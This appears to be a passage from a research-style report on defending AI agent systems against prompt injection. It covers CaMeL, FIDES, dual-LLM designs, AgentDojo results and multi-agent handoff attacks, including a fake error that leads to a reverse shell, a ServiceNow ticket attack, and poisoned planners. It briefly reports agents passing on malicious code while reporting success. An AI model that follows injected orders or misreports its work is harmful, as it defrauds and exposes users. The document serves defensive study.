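A separate measure, which the paper calls StepShift, doesn't depend on the reviewer. It is the number of edits needed to turn the normal plan into the attacked one, divided by the length of the longer plan, so 0 means no change and 1 means that every step differs. Planners also vary when nobody attacks them, and the paper's main results do not subtract this variation. The appendix gives the figures needed to do so. Averaged over the tasks and attacks, they come to:

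| Model | Attacked plans the reviewer flagged | Change without an attack | Change under attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| o1 | 37% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After this subtraction, the ranking looks quite different. Attacks changed GPT-5's plans less than GPT-4o's, and much less than those of Llama-3.3-70B, whose reviewer flagged nothing. The subtraction is crude, since an edit count treats a harmless rewording and a stolen payment alike. But it still shows that the headline number reflects how readily the reviewer flags problems at least as much as how vulnerable the planner is.

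*PlanFlip* credits DeepSeek-R1's perfect resistance to step-by-step reasoning, but o1 is also a reasoning model, and its plans changed. DeepSeek-R1's plans did not vary, even between unattacked runs with some randomness switched on. This could be remarkable stability or a technical fault, such as the system falling back on a fixed plan when it fails to read the model's output.

The paper's other main claim, which is more interesting for the company, is that whatever misleads a planner also misleads a reviewer built on the same model. The evidence comes from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, whose plans changed a lot under attack and whose reviewers approved nearly everything. To check that the changes departed from the goal, the researchers asked outside models to score how well each plan fitted the goal, from 0 to 1. Normal plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the reviewer had approved scored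 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama.

The reviewers did miss something, but it is less clear whether they missed it because they shared a model with the planner. In the paper's formal description, the reviewer receives the goal, the plan and the results but not the injected text, so the text could not have swayed it directly. One of the two supposedly independent judges was Llama-3.3-70B itself, and its scores agreed closely with the other judge's. When asked to critique its own plan for fit with the goal, GPT-4o caught between 0% and 10% of the attacks, depending on the type, which fits the blind-spot theory. Llama caught between 30% and 100%. Since Llama had approved everything as a reviewer but found many of the attacks when asked a different question, the reviewer's instructions seem to be part of the problem.

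### A different model, or less to read

Even so, there is a good general argument for using a different model as the reviewer. If an attack corrupts the plan with probability p, and the reviewer approves a corrupt plan with probability m, the attack succeeds with probability p × m. When both are 0.3, 9% of attacks succeed. But m is measured only on plans from attacks that have already fooled the planner. If a reviewer running the same model finds all of those plans as convincing as the planner did, m is 1 and 30% of attacks succeed, however well the reviewer catches bad plans in general.

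The case for using a reviewer model from another company is stronger when the planner is compromised. If poisoned training makes the planner favor an attacker's account number, a second copy of the same model will favor it too. Another company's model probably won't, unless both models were trained on the same poisoned data.

*PlanFlip* tested a version of this idea in which a model from a different family wrote its own plan for the same goal, and the system raised an alarm if the two plans differed by more than 0.4 on the edit scale. Depending on the type of attack, this caught 80% to 100% of attacks for Llama-3.3-70B and 43% to 89% for GPT-4o.

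These numbers are hard to trust fully for two reasons. First, the second planner was a different model and never saw the injected text, so the test can't separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of removing that text. A second copy of the original model, given only the goal, might have done as well, but nobody ran that comparison. Second, the check flagged 100% of DeepSeek-R1's plans, which the attacks had not changed. Two competent planners can write different plans, and a detector that compares their steps will flag the difference whether or not there is an attack. The detection rates cover only attacked runs, so they don't show how often the company would have to investigate a good plan.

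Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help if it accepts the same forged letter as genuine. The alternative is to limit what the reviewer reads, as Google does in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component called the User Alignment Critic. Chrome's agent has a planning model that reads web pages, which exposes it to prompt injection. Before the browser carries out a proposed action, the critic decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

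The critic is a separate model, but Google built both it and the planner with Gemini, so the design relies more on giving the critic clean input than on differences between the models. That is a sensible defense against hostile web pages, but Parker says only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly". The planner still chooses the action that the metadata describes. If the metadata includes anything the planner wrote, such as the text of a message, a page could influence the critic through the planner.

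The feedback that helps an honest planner correct itself may also be a weakness, because it would help a compromised planner learn which proposals get through. Limiting retries would reduce how much the planner can learn.

There is little public evidence on how well the critic works. Parker reports that Google automatically generates malicious test sites and tracks the attack success rate after each engineering change, but gives no rates. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same design as part of Chrome's auto browse feature, also without figures. Google offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

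Researchers at the University of Washington examined seven browsers with AI agents and presented their results in April 2026. They carried out an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in which one website stole information from another open in the same browser. They found the conditions for a similar attack in Chrome with Gemini but did not carry one out. Their results concern the separation between websites, so they provide little evidence about whether the critic would have vetoed the harmful step.

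In the company's case, a reviewer that sees only actions would stop some attacks. If the planner proposed forwarding last month's correspondence to a stranger, the reviewer would veto it because the owner only asked to pay an invoice. A proposal to pay Acme $480 would probably pass because it matches the request. The reviewer could notice that the account number is new only if it had a list of suppliers that the planner can't edit, and at that point a simple rule or a phone call from the owner might work better. It would have to read the letter to notice the forgery, which would expose it to the attacker's text as well. A reviewer that judges one action at a time also can't see what the planner left out. If the plan skips the search for duplicates, the reviewer sees only a payment the owner asked for.

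## How do dual-model designs keep untrusted text away from the model with authority?

Some part of the company's system has to read Acme's letter, and a forged letter may mislead whatever reads it. Dual-model designs therefore use a model that cannot act to read such content. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the version that later designs build on. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted content. Willison assumes that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment".

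A third component, the controller, is ordinary software that runs the tools, calls both models and stores the results. When a tool returns text that a stranger may have written, the controller saves the text under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can use that name in later steps without seeing the text.

Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of the latest email:

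1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and assigns it to `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarize `$VAR1`.
5. The controller puts the email's text into that prompt, stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
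6. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only write a bad summary. The model that can delete emails never reads the order. But the user reads the summary, and Willison warns that it could persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

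He allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model sees only names. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called his own dual-model proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

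### The right step with the wrong address

The pattern is still open to data-flow attacks. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract both, fetch the document, and send it. An attacker who can write in the notes gets the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document to that address, which it handles only as the variable `$VAR2`.

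This example comes from the paper that introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepts that it shows a flaw in his dual-model design that he hadn't known about. Dongol finds the same flaw in a formal model, where the split stops injected tool calls but doesn't keep injected content out of a value the plan uses.

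As with a false account number on an invoice, a false statement in the notes that Bob has a new address would be enough for the attack to work without an injected instruction.

### How CaMeL checks the values

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps Willison's two models, but the privileged model writes the whole program at the start. For the bill-paying company, the program might look like this:

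```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Acme")
details = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the amount and the account number", invoice,
    output_schema=PaymentDetails)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The privileged model writes this code from the owner's request alone, before any component opens the invoice. The designers chose a restricted form of Python because language models already write Python well.

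A custom interpreter then runs the program. It parses the code and executes each part itself, so it can keep a record beside every value. When it reaches the second statement, it calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in the form the program specifies, here an amount and an account number. That requirement would rule out a long memo in place of the account number, but not the wrong account number.

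Each value has a provenance label, which records the value's source and who may read it. The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they don't give the holder permission to do anything. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. The interpreter treats `details` and the account number inside it as untrusted because a stranger could have written the invoice.

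Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy to the labels of the inputs. The company's policy for `send_money` could require that the account number come from the owner or match a list of known suppliers. The attacker's account number would fail both tests, so CaMeL would stop and ask the owner. CaMeL would also stop the payment if Acme really had changed banks, because the policy does not detect fraud.

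### What AgentDojo tests

Most published results for these designs come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures both usefulness and security. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with each attacker's goal in the same simulated environment (workspace, Slack, travel or banking), which gives 629 attacked cases. *AGENTCAP* (2026) reports that a newer version of the benchmark has 949, so results from different papers may not cover the same attacks.

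Researchers usually report the share of tasks that an agent solves without an attack, the share it solves under attack, and the attack success rate. Ordinary code determines each outcome from the agent's answer and the final state of the simulated environment, which avoids the risk of an injection fooling a language model used as the judge.

AgentDojo's standard attack inserts a message telling the agent to perform another task before the user's. When the message used the correct names for the user and the model, the attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. A simple defense, in which the model chose its tools before seeing any untrusted data, reduced the rate to 7.5%. The tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack in only 17% of cases. AgentDojo therefore mostly tests whether an attacker can add steps, which dual-model designs are best at stopping.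 It tests much less whether an attacker can corrupt a value inside a legitimate step.

### How well CaMeL does

The first version of the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL solves 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the same figure and attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted inputs as equally risky. The revised CaMeL paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The later figure is better to quote because it comes with a baseline.

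Other researchers have had less success with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and ran it on all 629 attacked cases. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own defense solved 59. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL with small models in three of the environments. CaMeL solved 52.6% of the tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 77.2% for the undefended model, and 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 66.7%.

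*AutoDojo* also generates its own attacks as well as using a fixed set. Against CaMeL, the generated attacks did no better than the fixed ones, succeeding 1.8% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and never with GPT-4o-mini. The security results therefore seem to replicate better than the usefulness results. The reruns use different models and software, so they don't refute the original figures, but the company would be unwise to expect 77% on its own tasks.

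*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which found the retry-loop leak described earlier, reran CaMeL in AgentDojo's banking environment with the policy checks on and off. Some runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
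| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped five attacks and kept CaMeL from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise solve. Almost all of the measured security came from committing to a program before anything read the hostile text. In 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attack needs a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the program includes steps that an attacker could exploit, yet CaMeL without policies resisted the attack in 279 of 282 runs. One likely reason is that most of the attack texts tell the agent to take an extra action rather than try to get a false account number out of the quarantined model.

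The benchmark barely tests the attack the policies are meant to stop, so these numbers may make the policies look less worthwhile than they are. A thief who knew how the company's assistant worked would put a false account number in the invoice instead of trying to add a step.

In two of the five successful attacks, the attacker controlled the agent without changing its program. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file chose the actions. With the policies off, nothing limited what the file could make the program do.

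CaMeL's original evaluation also recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a document specified, and the attacker had written the document. The CaMeL paper places that case outside its threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

### FIDES plans one action at a time

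CaMeL's program can contain branches, but the privileged model has to write them before the program reads the invoice. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each action after the previous one has finished. FIDES labels data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read it). Combined data is untrusted if any part is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the whole.

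The planner's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, has a label too. When a tool returns something that would make this label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Unlike Willison's controller, FIDES hides only the fields that would restrict the label further. After fetching Acme's email, the planner might see the trusted date and a variable name in place of the untrusted body.

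The planner can then pass the variable to a tool unread, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable. It can also inspect the variable, but this brings the text into its own context and makes that context untrusted. The policy then blocks the planner from taking consequential actions, such as paying the invoice, without help. FIDES can relax this rule when the text can only be one of a few fixed choices.

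Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and compared it with an ordinary agent that decides one step at a time. The share of tasks solved without an attack was:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

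Hiding text in variables reversed part of the drop in task completion that the policies caused, except in the travel environment, where the policies caused no drop for the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 points to 16. Many of the remaining failures in banking were intentional. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policies block the transaction.

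The researchers checked by hand whether the attacks AgentDojo counted as successful had really worked. They counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with policies. The 21 succeeded because nothing prevented the planner from inspecting hostile text and then continuing as usual.

FIDES can require a tool's inputs to be trusted, but the policies in the test that gave the zero result did not check them. They mainly checked whether the planner had decided on the action in a trusted context. If a quarantined model had extracted a false account number and the planner had passed it on unread, those policies could have let the payment through. To prevent this, the company would need to require trusted inputs, which would also block payments to genuine account numbers taken from invoices.

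### What each design gives up

Willison's pattern takes the least work to build, but it leaves the recipient's address unprotected. CaMeL protects the address but follows a fixed plan, so if Acme's email turns out to be a credit note and the program has no branch for one, the run fails or does the wrong thing. FIDES can react to the credit note, but if its planner has to read the email to do so, it then needs a person's help before it can do anything consequential.

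FIDES also calls its planner far more often. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) built agents of both types to operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens that an undefended agent used, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sent the planner the full history at every step. Screen-based tasks need many steps, so the difference should be smaller for a shorter task such as paying a bill. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent.

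Someone also has to write the policies. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller expect organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. The CaMeL paper lists policy upkeep as a limitation, along with the risk that users who see too many approval requests will approve everything.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons make these designs look worse than they are. Researchers typically compare the number of tasks a defended agent finishes without human approval with the number finished by an undefended agent that in effect has unlimited approval. In practice, a careful company would make an undefended agent ask before every payment. When Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues counted approvals on AgentDojo, even basic label tracking reduced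 them by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the planner knows the policies and can ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But endorsement makes everything in the document trusted, so an owner who endorsed Acme's forged letter would give the attacker's account number the same standing as the owner's own instructions.

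### If the privileged model is compromised

All of these designs assume an honest planner. Costa and colleagues treat the language models, the user's messages, the system messages and the tool descriptions as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues trust the user, the planner's model and the tools, and say CaMeL does too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CaMeL, add that these patterns don't stop an injection in the user's own prompt. Tallam and Miller propose screening that prompt for suspicious phrases and links, which might catch a careless attack but wouldn't stop a planner whose training was poisoned.

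Suppose poisoned training makes the company's privileged model favor an attacker's account for Acme. It writes a short program that pays $480 to that account, and CaMeL's interpreter runs the program faithfully. Control-flow integrity is no help, because the attacker's step is already in the program. CaMeL's protections then divide as follows:

| Protection | Against hostile text | Against a compromised privileged model |
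|---|---|---|
| Program written before any untrusted text arrives | Prevents the text from adding steps | None |
| Quarantined model has no tools | Prevents the text from calling tools directly | None, since the program decides what happens to its answers |
| Privileged model sees no values | Keeps injections away from the planner | Partial: the model can't read the data, but its program can move it |
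| Program can use only the tools supplied | Limits the damage | Still limits the damage |
| Policy check at each tool call | Stops untrusted values from reaching sensitive tools | Still binds, but only as far as its rules go |
| Owner's approval | Lets the owner refuse | Still works if the owner can recognize a bad request |

The mechanisms in the first two rows provide nearly all of the security that AgentDojo measures. The policy checks caused many tasks to fail in the banking tests and stopped few attacks, but they provide most of the remaining protection once the planner is hostile.

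Which attacks a rule can stop depends on what it checks. A rule that rejects account numbers from untrusted documents would not catch the poisoned model's payment, because the model wrote that account number into the program itself instead of taking it from a document. FIDES has the same weakness because it gives the planner's output the same label as the planner's context. If the planner has read only trusted text, FIDES treats its account number as trusted. A rule that checks the account number against a list of suppliers would stop the payment, as long as the privileged model can't edit the list.

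Labels should protect secrets better than they protect payments, because a confidentiality label is attached to the data and a compromised planner can't change it by writing a different program. If only the company and Acme may read an email, a policy can block sending it to anyone else, whatever the program contains (apart from leaks in CaMeL's label tracking). *The LLMbda Calculus* proves for its own language that even a fully compromised model's plan must comply with the policies on the tools. This guarantee is weaker for plans that are allowed to reclassify untrusted data as trusted, since a hostile planner could do that freely.

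Some policies drop this protection. Kolluri and colleagues allow a tool to send data out if the recipients may read it, or if the planner made the decision in a trusted context. The second condition lets an honest planner send a private file to someone new when the user has good reason to. But a compromised planner also meets that condition if it has read nothing untrusted, so it could send the company's correspondence to anyone. To guard against such a planner, the company should require both conditions.

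It also matters which model writes the policy. *AGENTCAP* compares itself with Progent, a defense configured in that test so that the acting model also generated the policies while the agent ran. If compromised, that model could have written itself a permissive policy. *Trident* (2026) uses a separate model for the policy, which receives the user's task, a basic policy and the tool definitions, but never the planner's proposals, tool results or approval requests. A compromised planner therefore has no way to argue for an exception. The drawback is that a legitimate need outside the policy may have to go to the user.

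Few tests include a planner that is already compromised. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes close by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the model had chosen it, so the outcome depends mainly on enforcement outside the model. The test covers 609 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and attacks. Even without a defense, some inserted calls did not achieve the attacker's goal because an earlier step had not happened, so a failed attack does not always mean the defense worked. The paper traces four of the cases it examined to a missing rule about a combination of actions, which perfect enforcement of the existing policy would not have fixed.

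## Can text in a handoff give the next agent new orders?

CaMeL and FIDES each protect a single agent, but many systems have several. The bill-paying company might give one agent the mailbox and another the bank account, with an orchestrator that divides the owner's requests between them. The orchestrator is the planner, the payment agent is an executor, and every message between them is a handoff artifact. If the orchestrator pastes part of an invoice into its message, a stranger's text reaches the payment agent in the same place as the owner's orders.

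### Why a message from another agent reads as an order

Chat models receive their input as a series of messages, each labeled with a role such as developer, user or tool. Their makers want them to give some roles more authority than others. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into certain harmful categories. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to the instructions of its "principals", who include the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it.

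When one agent calls another, the caller usually takes the user's place. For example, one implementation of Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, gives the sending agent's messages the role "user" in its code on Docs.rs. This makes sense because a payment agent that ignored the orchestrator would be useless, but the role applies to the whole message, including anything the orchestrator copied from elsewhere.

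OpenAI has tried to handle this with a rule that models should treat instructions inside quoted text or tool output as information. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an early version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The rule can only work if the sender marks the quotation and the model respects the marks, and an orchestrator that summarizes an invoice in its own words has no quotation to mark.

The software around the models often adds no further check. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four widely used agent frameworks had no built-in way to confine an agent, and the fourth had only a partial one. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) calls the resulting weakness a modern confused deputy problem, in which a compromised agent with few permissions forges a message and a more privileged agent acts on it.

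### A fake error message

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Their attacker controls only a web page or a file, which the user innocently asks the system to open. The simplest version goes like this:

1. The orchestrator tells a file-reading agent to open the file.
2. The file starts with a fake security error, according to which the reader must run the file as a Python program to get access. Malicious code follows.
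3. The file-reading agent passes the error on to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator tells a code-running agent to run the file.
5. The code opens a reverse shell, which gives the attacker a command line on the user's computer.

The main experiment used a longer version, in which a web page first led the system to download the malicious file. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but used only the two GPT models on Crew AI. They used three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times. The malicious code ran 45% to 64% of the time when averaged over the models, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. With GPT-4o-mini and one of AutoGen's orchestrators, it ran every time. The published averages may be too low, since simple averages of the paper's per-model figures range from 49%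 to 77%.

GPT-4o never opened a reverse shell when the user asked for one directly, and usually refused. In the attack, it ran the reverse-shell code 58% to 90% of the time. Triedman and colleagues explain this as a confused deputy problem. The orchestrator trusts the other agents to report honestly on their work, so the attacker's request reaches it as an ordinary report from a trusted agent.

They consider this a different kind of attack from prompt injection, partly because three older injection texts succeeded at most 1% of the time. But with the fake error, too, a model treats text in a document as an instruction. The comparison mainly suggests that an injection works better when it looks like a routine status report than when it openly gives new orders.

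One agent's refusal didn't always protect the system either. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote a reverse shell with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

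These models date from 2024, and results with newer ones vary a lot. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested four models, with 36 runs each, against an attack that passes from agent to agent. The attack compromised the system in most runs with two of the models, in half with a third and in none with the fourth. Stricter instructions to the agents helped some models and not others. In a much smaller test, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found that a single injected request failed in all five runs against a root agent with sub-agents, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five runs.

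### Four defenses in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested defenses on a system that analyzes financial documents using an orchestrator and five other agents, for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope, and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

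They then added four defenses:

- Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it.
- A sanitizer at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and uses a small classifier to look for instructions.
- Access rules outside the models restrict each agent to the tools for its role.
- An anomaly detector flags unusual traffic, such as a message to an unexpected recipient.

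The success rates were:

| Defense | Attacks through user input | Through tool output | Through agents' messages | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizers | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
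| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defenses together reduced the overall rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting each category in the table by its number of attacks reproduces the 31.2%, but gives about 3.2% instead of 4.2%.

The effect of signatures is surprisingly large, given that a signature proves which agent sent a message, not where the content came from. If the company's mailbox agent repeats an instruction from an invoice, it will sign that message like any other. A compromised planner's orders would have valid signatures too. Signatures should therefore stop text that impersonates another agent, but they can't by themselves stop a real agent from passing on an attacker's words. Perhaps the effect is so large because the receiving agents also used the record of contributors.

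Restricting tools by role would still limit a compromised agent, and in the test no agent managed to use a tool outside its role. But on its own, this defense did nothing against attacks through messages. One likely reason is that an agent without a tool can ask an agent that has it to use it.

The researchers fixed the attack texts in advance. They had refined them against the agents' ordinary instructions, but not against the four defenses. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) shows how much adapting the text can matter, using a different defense for systems that answer medical questions. Attacks designed with knowledge of that defense succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. When the attacker could also rewrite the text after each answer, up to five times, the attacks succeeded in 27% to 35%. The 4.2% in the six-agent test would probably rise too if the attacker could keep rewriting the texts.

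### A support ticket that recruited a second agent

Researchers found a similar weakness in a commercial product in 2025. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT help desks, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, set up a user who could create support tickets but not read anyone else's. In the description of a new ticket, he told any agent that read it to copy in the text of another ticket, which this user had no right to see. If the agent couldn't do this itself, it was to find one that could.

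An administrator then triggered the attack by using an agent meant to read and categorize tickets. That agent recruited a second one that could change records, and the confidential text ended up in the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role and to email information out of the company.

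The attack relied on three defaults: the language model supported agent discovery, the platform put agents in the same team automatically, and it made new agents discoverable. The agents also ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. David C recommends instead that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text.

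ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended, according to The Hacker News (2025), and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* covers a separate flaw that AppOmni found in the same product, which let outsiders impersonate users and which ServiceNow patched. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but ServiceNow confirmed the behavior. The AI Agent Index, a catalog hosted at MIT, lists the case as risk research, not an incident.

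ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated in August 2026, describes a setting that limits an agent to the user's roles that are on an approved list. Without this setting, the agent inherits all of the user's roles. A short list would probably have prevented the agents from granting administrator rights. It might not have stopped the second agent from copying the ticket, since reading and updating tickets is that agent's job. AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve such actions and putting powerful agents in separate teams.

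### Three protected agents and one extra email

The ServiceNow agents read the attacker's text directly. CaMeL prevents the privileged model from doing this, so Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues investigated whether a multi-agent system is safe if every agent runs CaMeL (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

Their example has three agents. An SQL agent can query a database of job applicants, a notification agent can send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator delegates tasks to the other two. Each agent has its own privileged model, quarantined model and interpreter. All the models are GPT-5.2, and there are no policies on tool calls. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants' information. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

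The orchestrator's privileged model writes a program much like this:

```
records = sql_agent("Get all the job applicant records")
summary = quarantined_llm("Write a summary", records)
notification_agent("Send Julie this summary on Slack: " + summary)
```

The SQL agent writes a one-line program to query the database. The result includes the attacker's instruction, but the interpreter keeps it in a variable, and neither the SQL agent's privileged model nor the orchestrator's ever reads it. Both agents write the same programs with or without the attack.

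The third line of the orchestrator's program then joins the summary to the request for the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads all of it before writing a program. Without the attack, the program has one action:

```
send_slack_message("Julie", summary)
```

With the attack, it has two:

```
send_slack_message("Julie", summary)
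send_email(outside_address, summary)
```

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction to the next. The attacker got the data even though each agent followed a program written from input it had reason to trust.

Policies on the notification agent's tools might not have helped. The summary is labeled as untrusted in the orchestrator, but an ordinary message does not carry that label, so the next agent treats the text as the user's own words. A rule against putting untrusted values in emails would therefore not apply to it, though a fixed list of permitted recipients would still work.

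Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks on multi-agent systems. In the OMNI-Leak attack, hostile text in public data makes an SQL agent also query a private database. With CaMeL in each agent, this attack failed in all five trials because the text could not add a query to the SQL agent's program.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* also proves a general result about systems in which the agents form a tree, each agent calls only the ones directly below it, and each treats its caller as its user. If such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

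The proof depends on what the paper calls an expressivity assumption, which concerns the requests that users can make. It has two parts, and in both of them an agent's tools include the agents below it:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call it and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call the first and then call the second with an input that depends on the first result. The two can be the same tool.

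If an agent with the untrusted tool has another agent below it, then by the second part some request makes the upper agent call the tool and pass the result down in a message. Otherwise, there must be an agent above it. That agent can ask the lower one to use the tool and return the result (by the first part), then call the lower agent again with a message that depends on that result (by the second). In both cases, an agent plans from a message that contains or depends on untrusted data.

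The assumption is easy to meet, because people build these systems to look things up and act on what they find. But the proof shows only that at least one user request is exposed, not that all are. If the company's owner asks the assistant to pay the rent and gives the amount and account number, the orchestrator can write its message to the payment agent without any outside text. A request to pay Acme's latest invoice is exposed if the orchestrator copies the invoice into its message. The proof also doesn't show how often an attack would work, since an agent may ignore a hostile instruction it reads.

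### Separate channels for orders and data

A designer can escape the proof by making its second assumption false for messages between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues do this in multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL that gives each call to another agent two channels. The third line of the orchestrator's program becomes something like:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary provided to Julie on Slack",
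    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's privileged model reads the message but sees only the name of the opaque variable `summary`. It writes a program that fetches the value at runtime and passes it to the Slack tool. The attacker's instruction may appear in what Julie receives, but it never reaches a model that plans.

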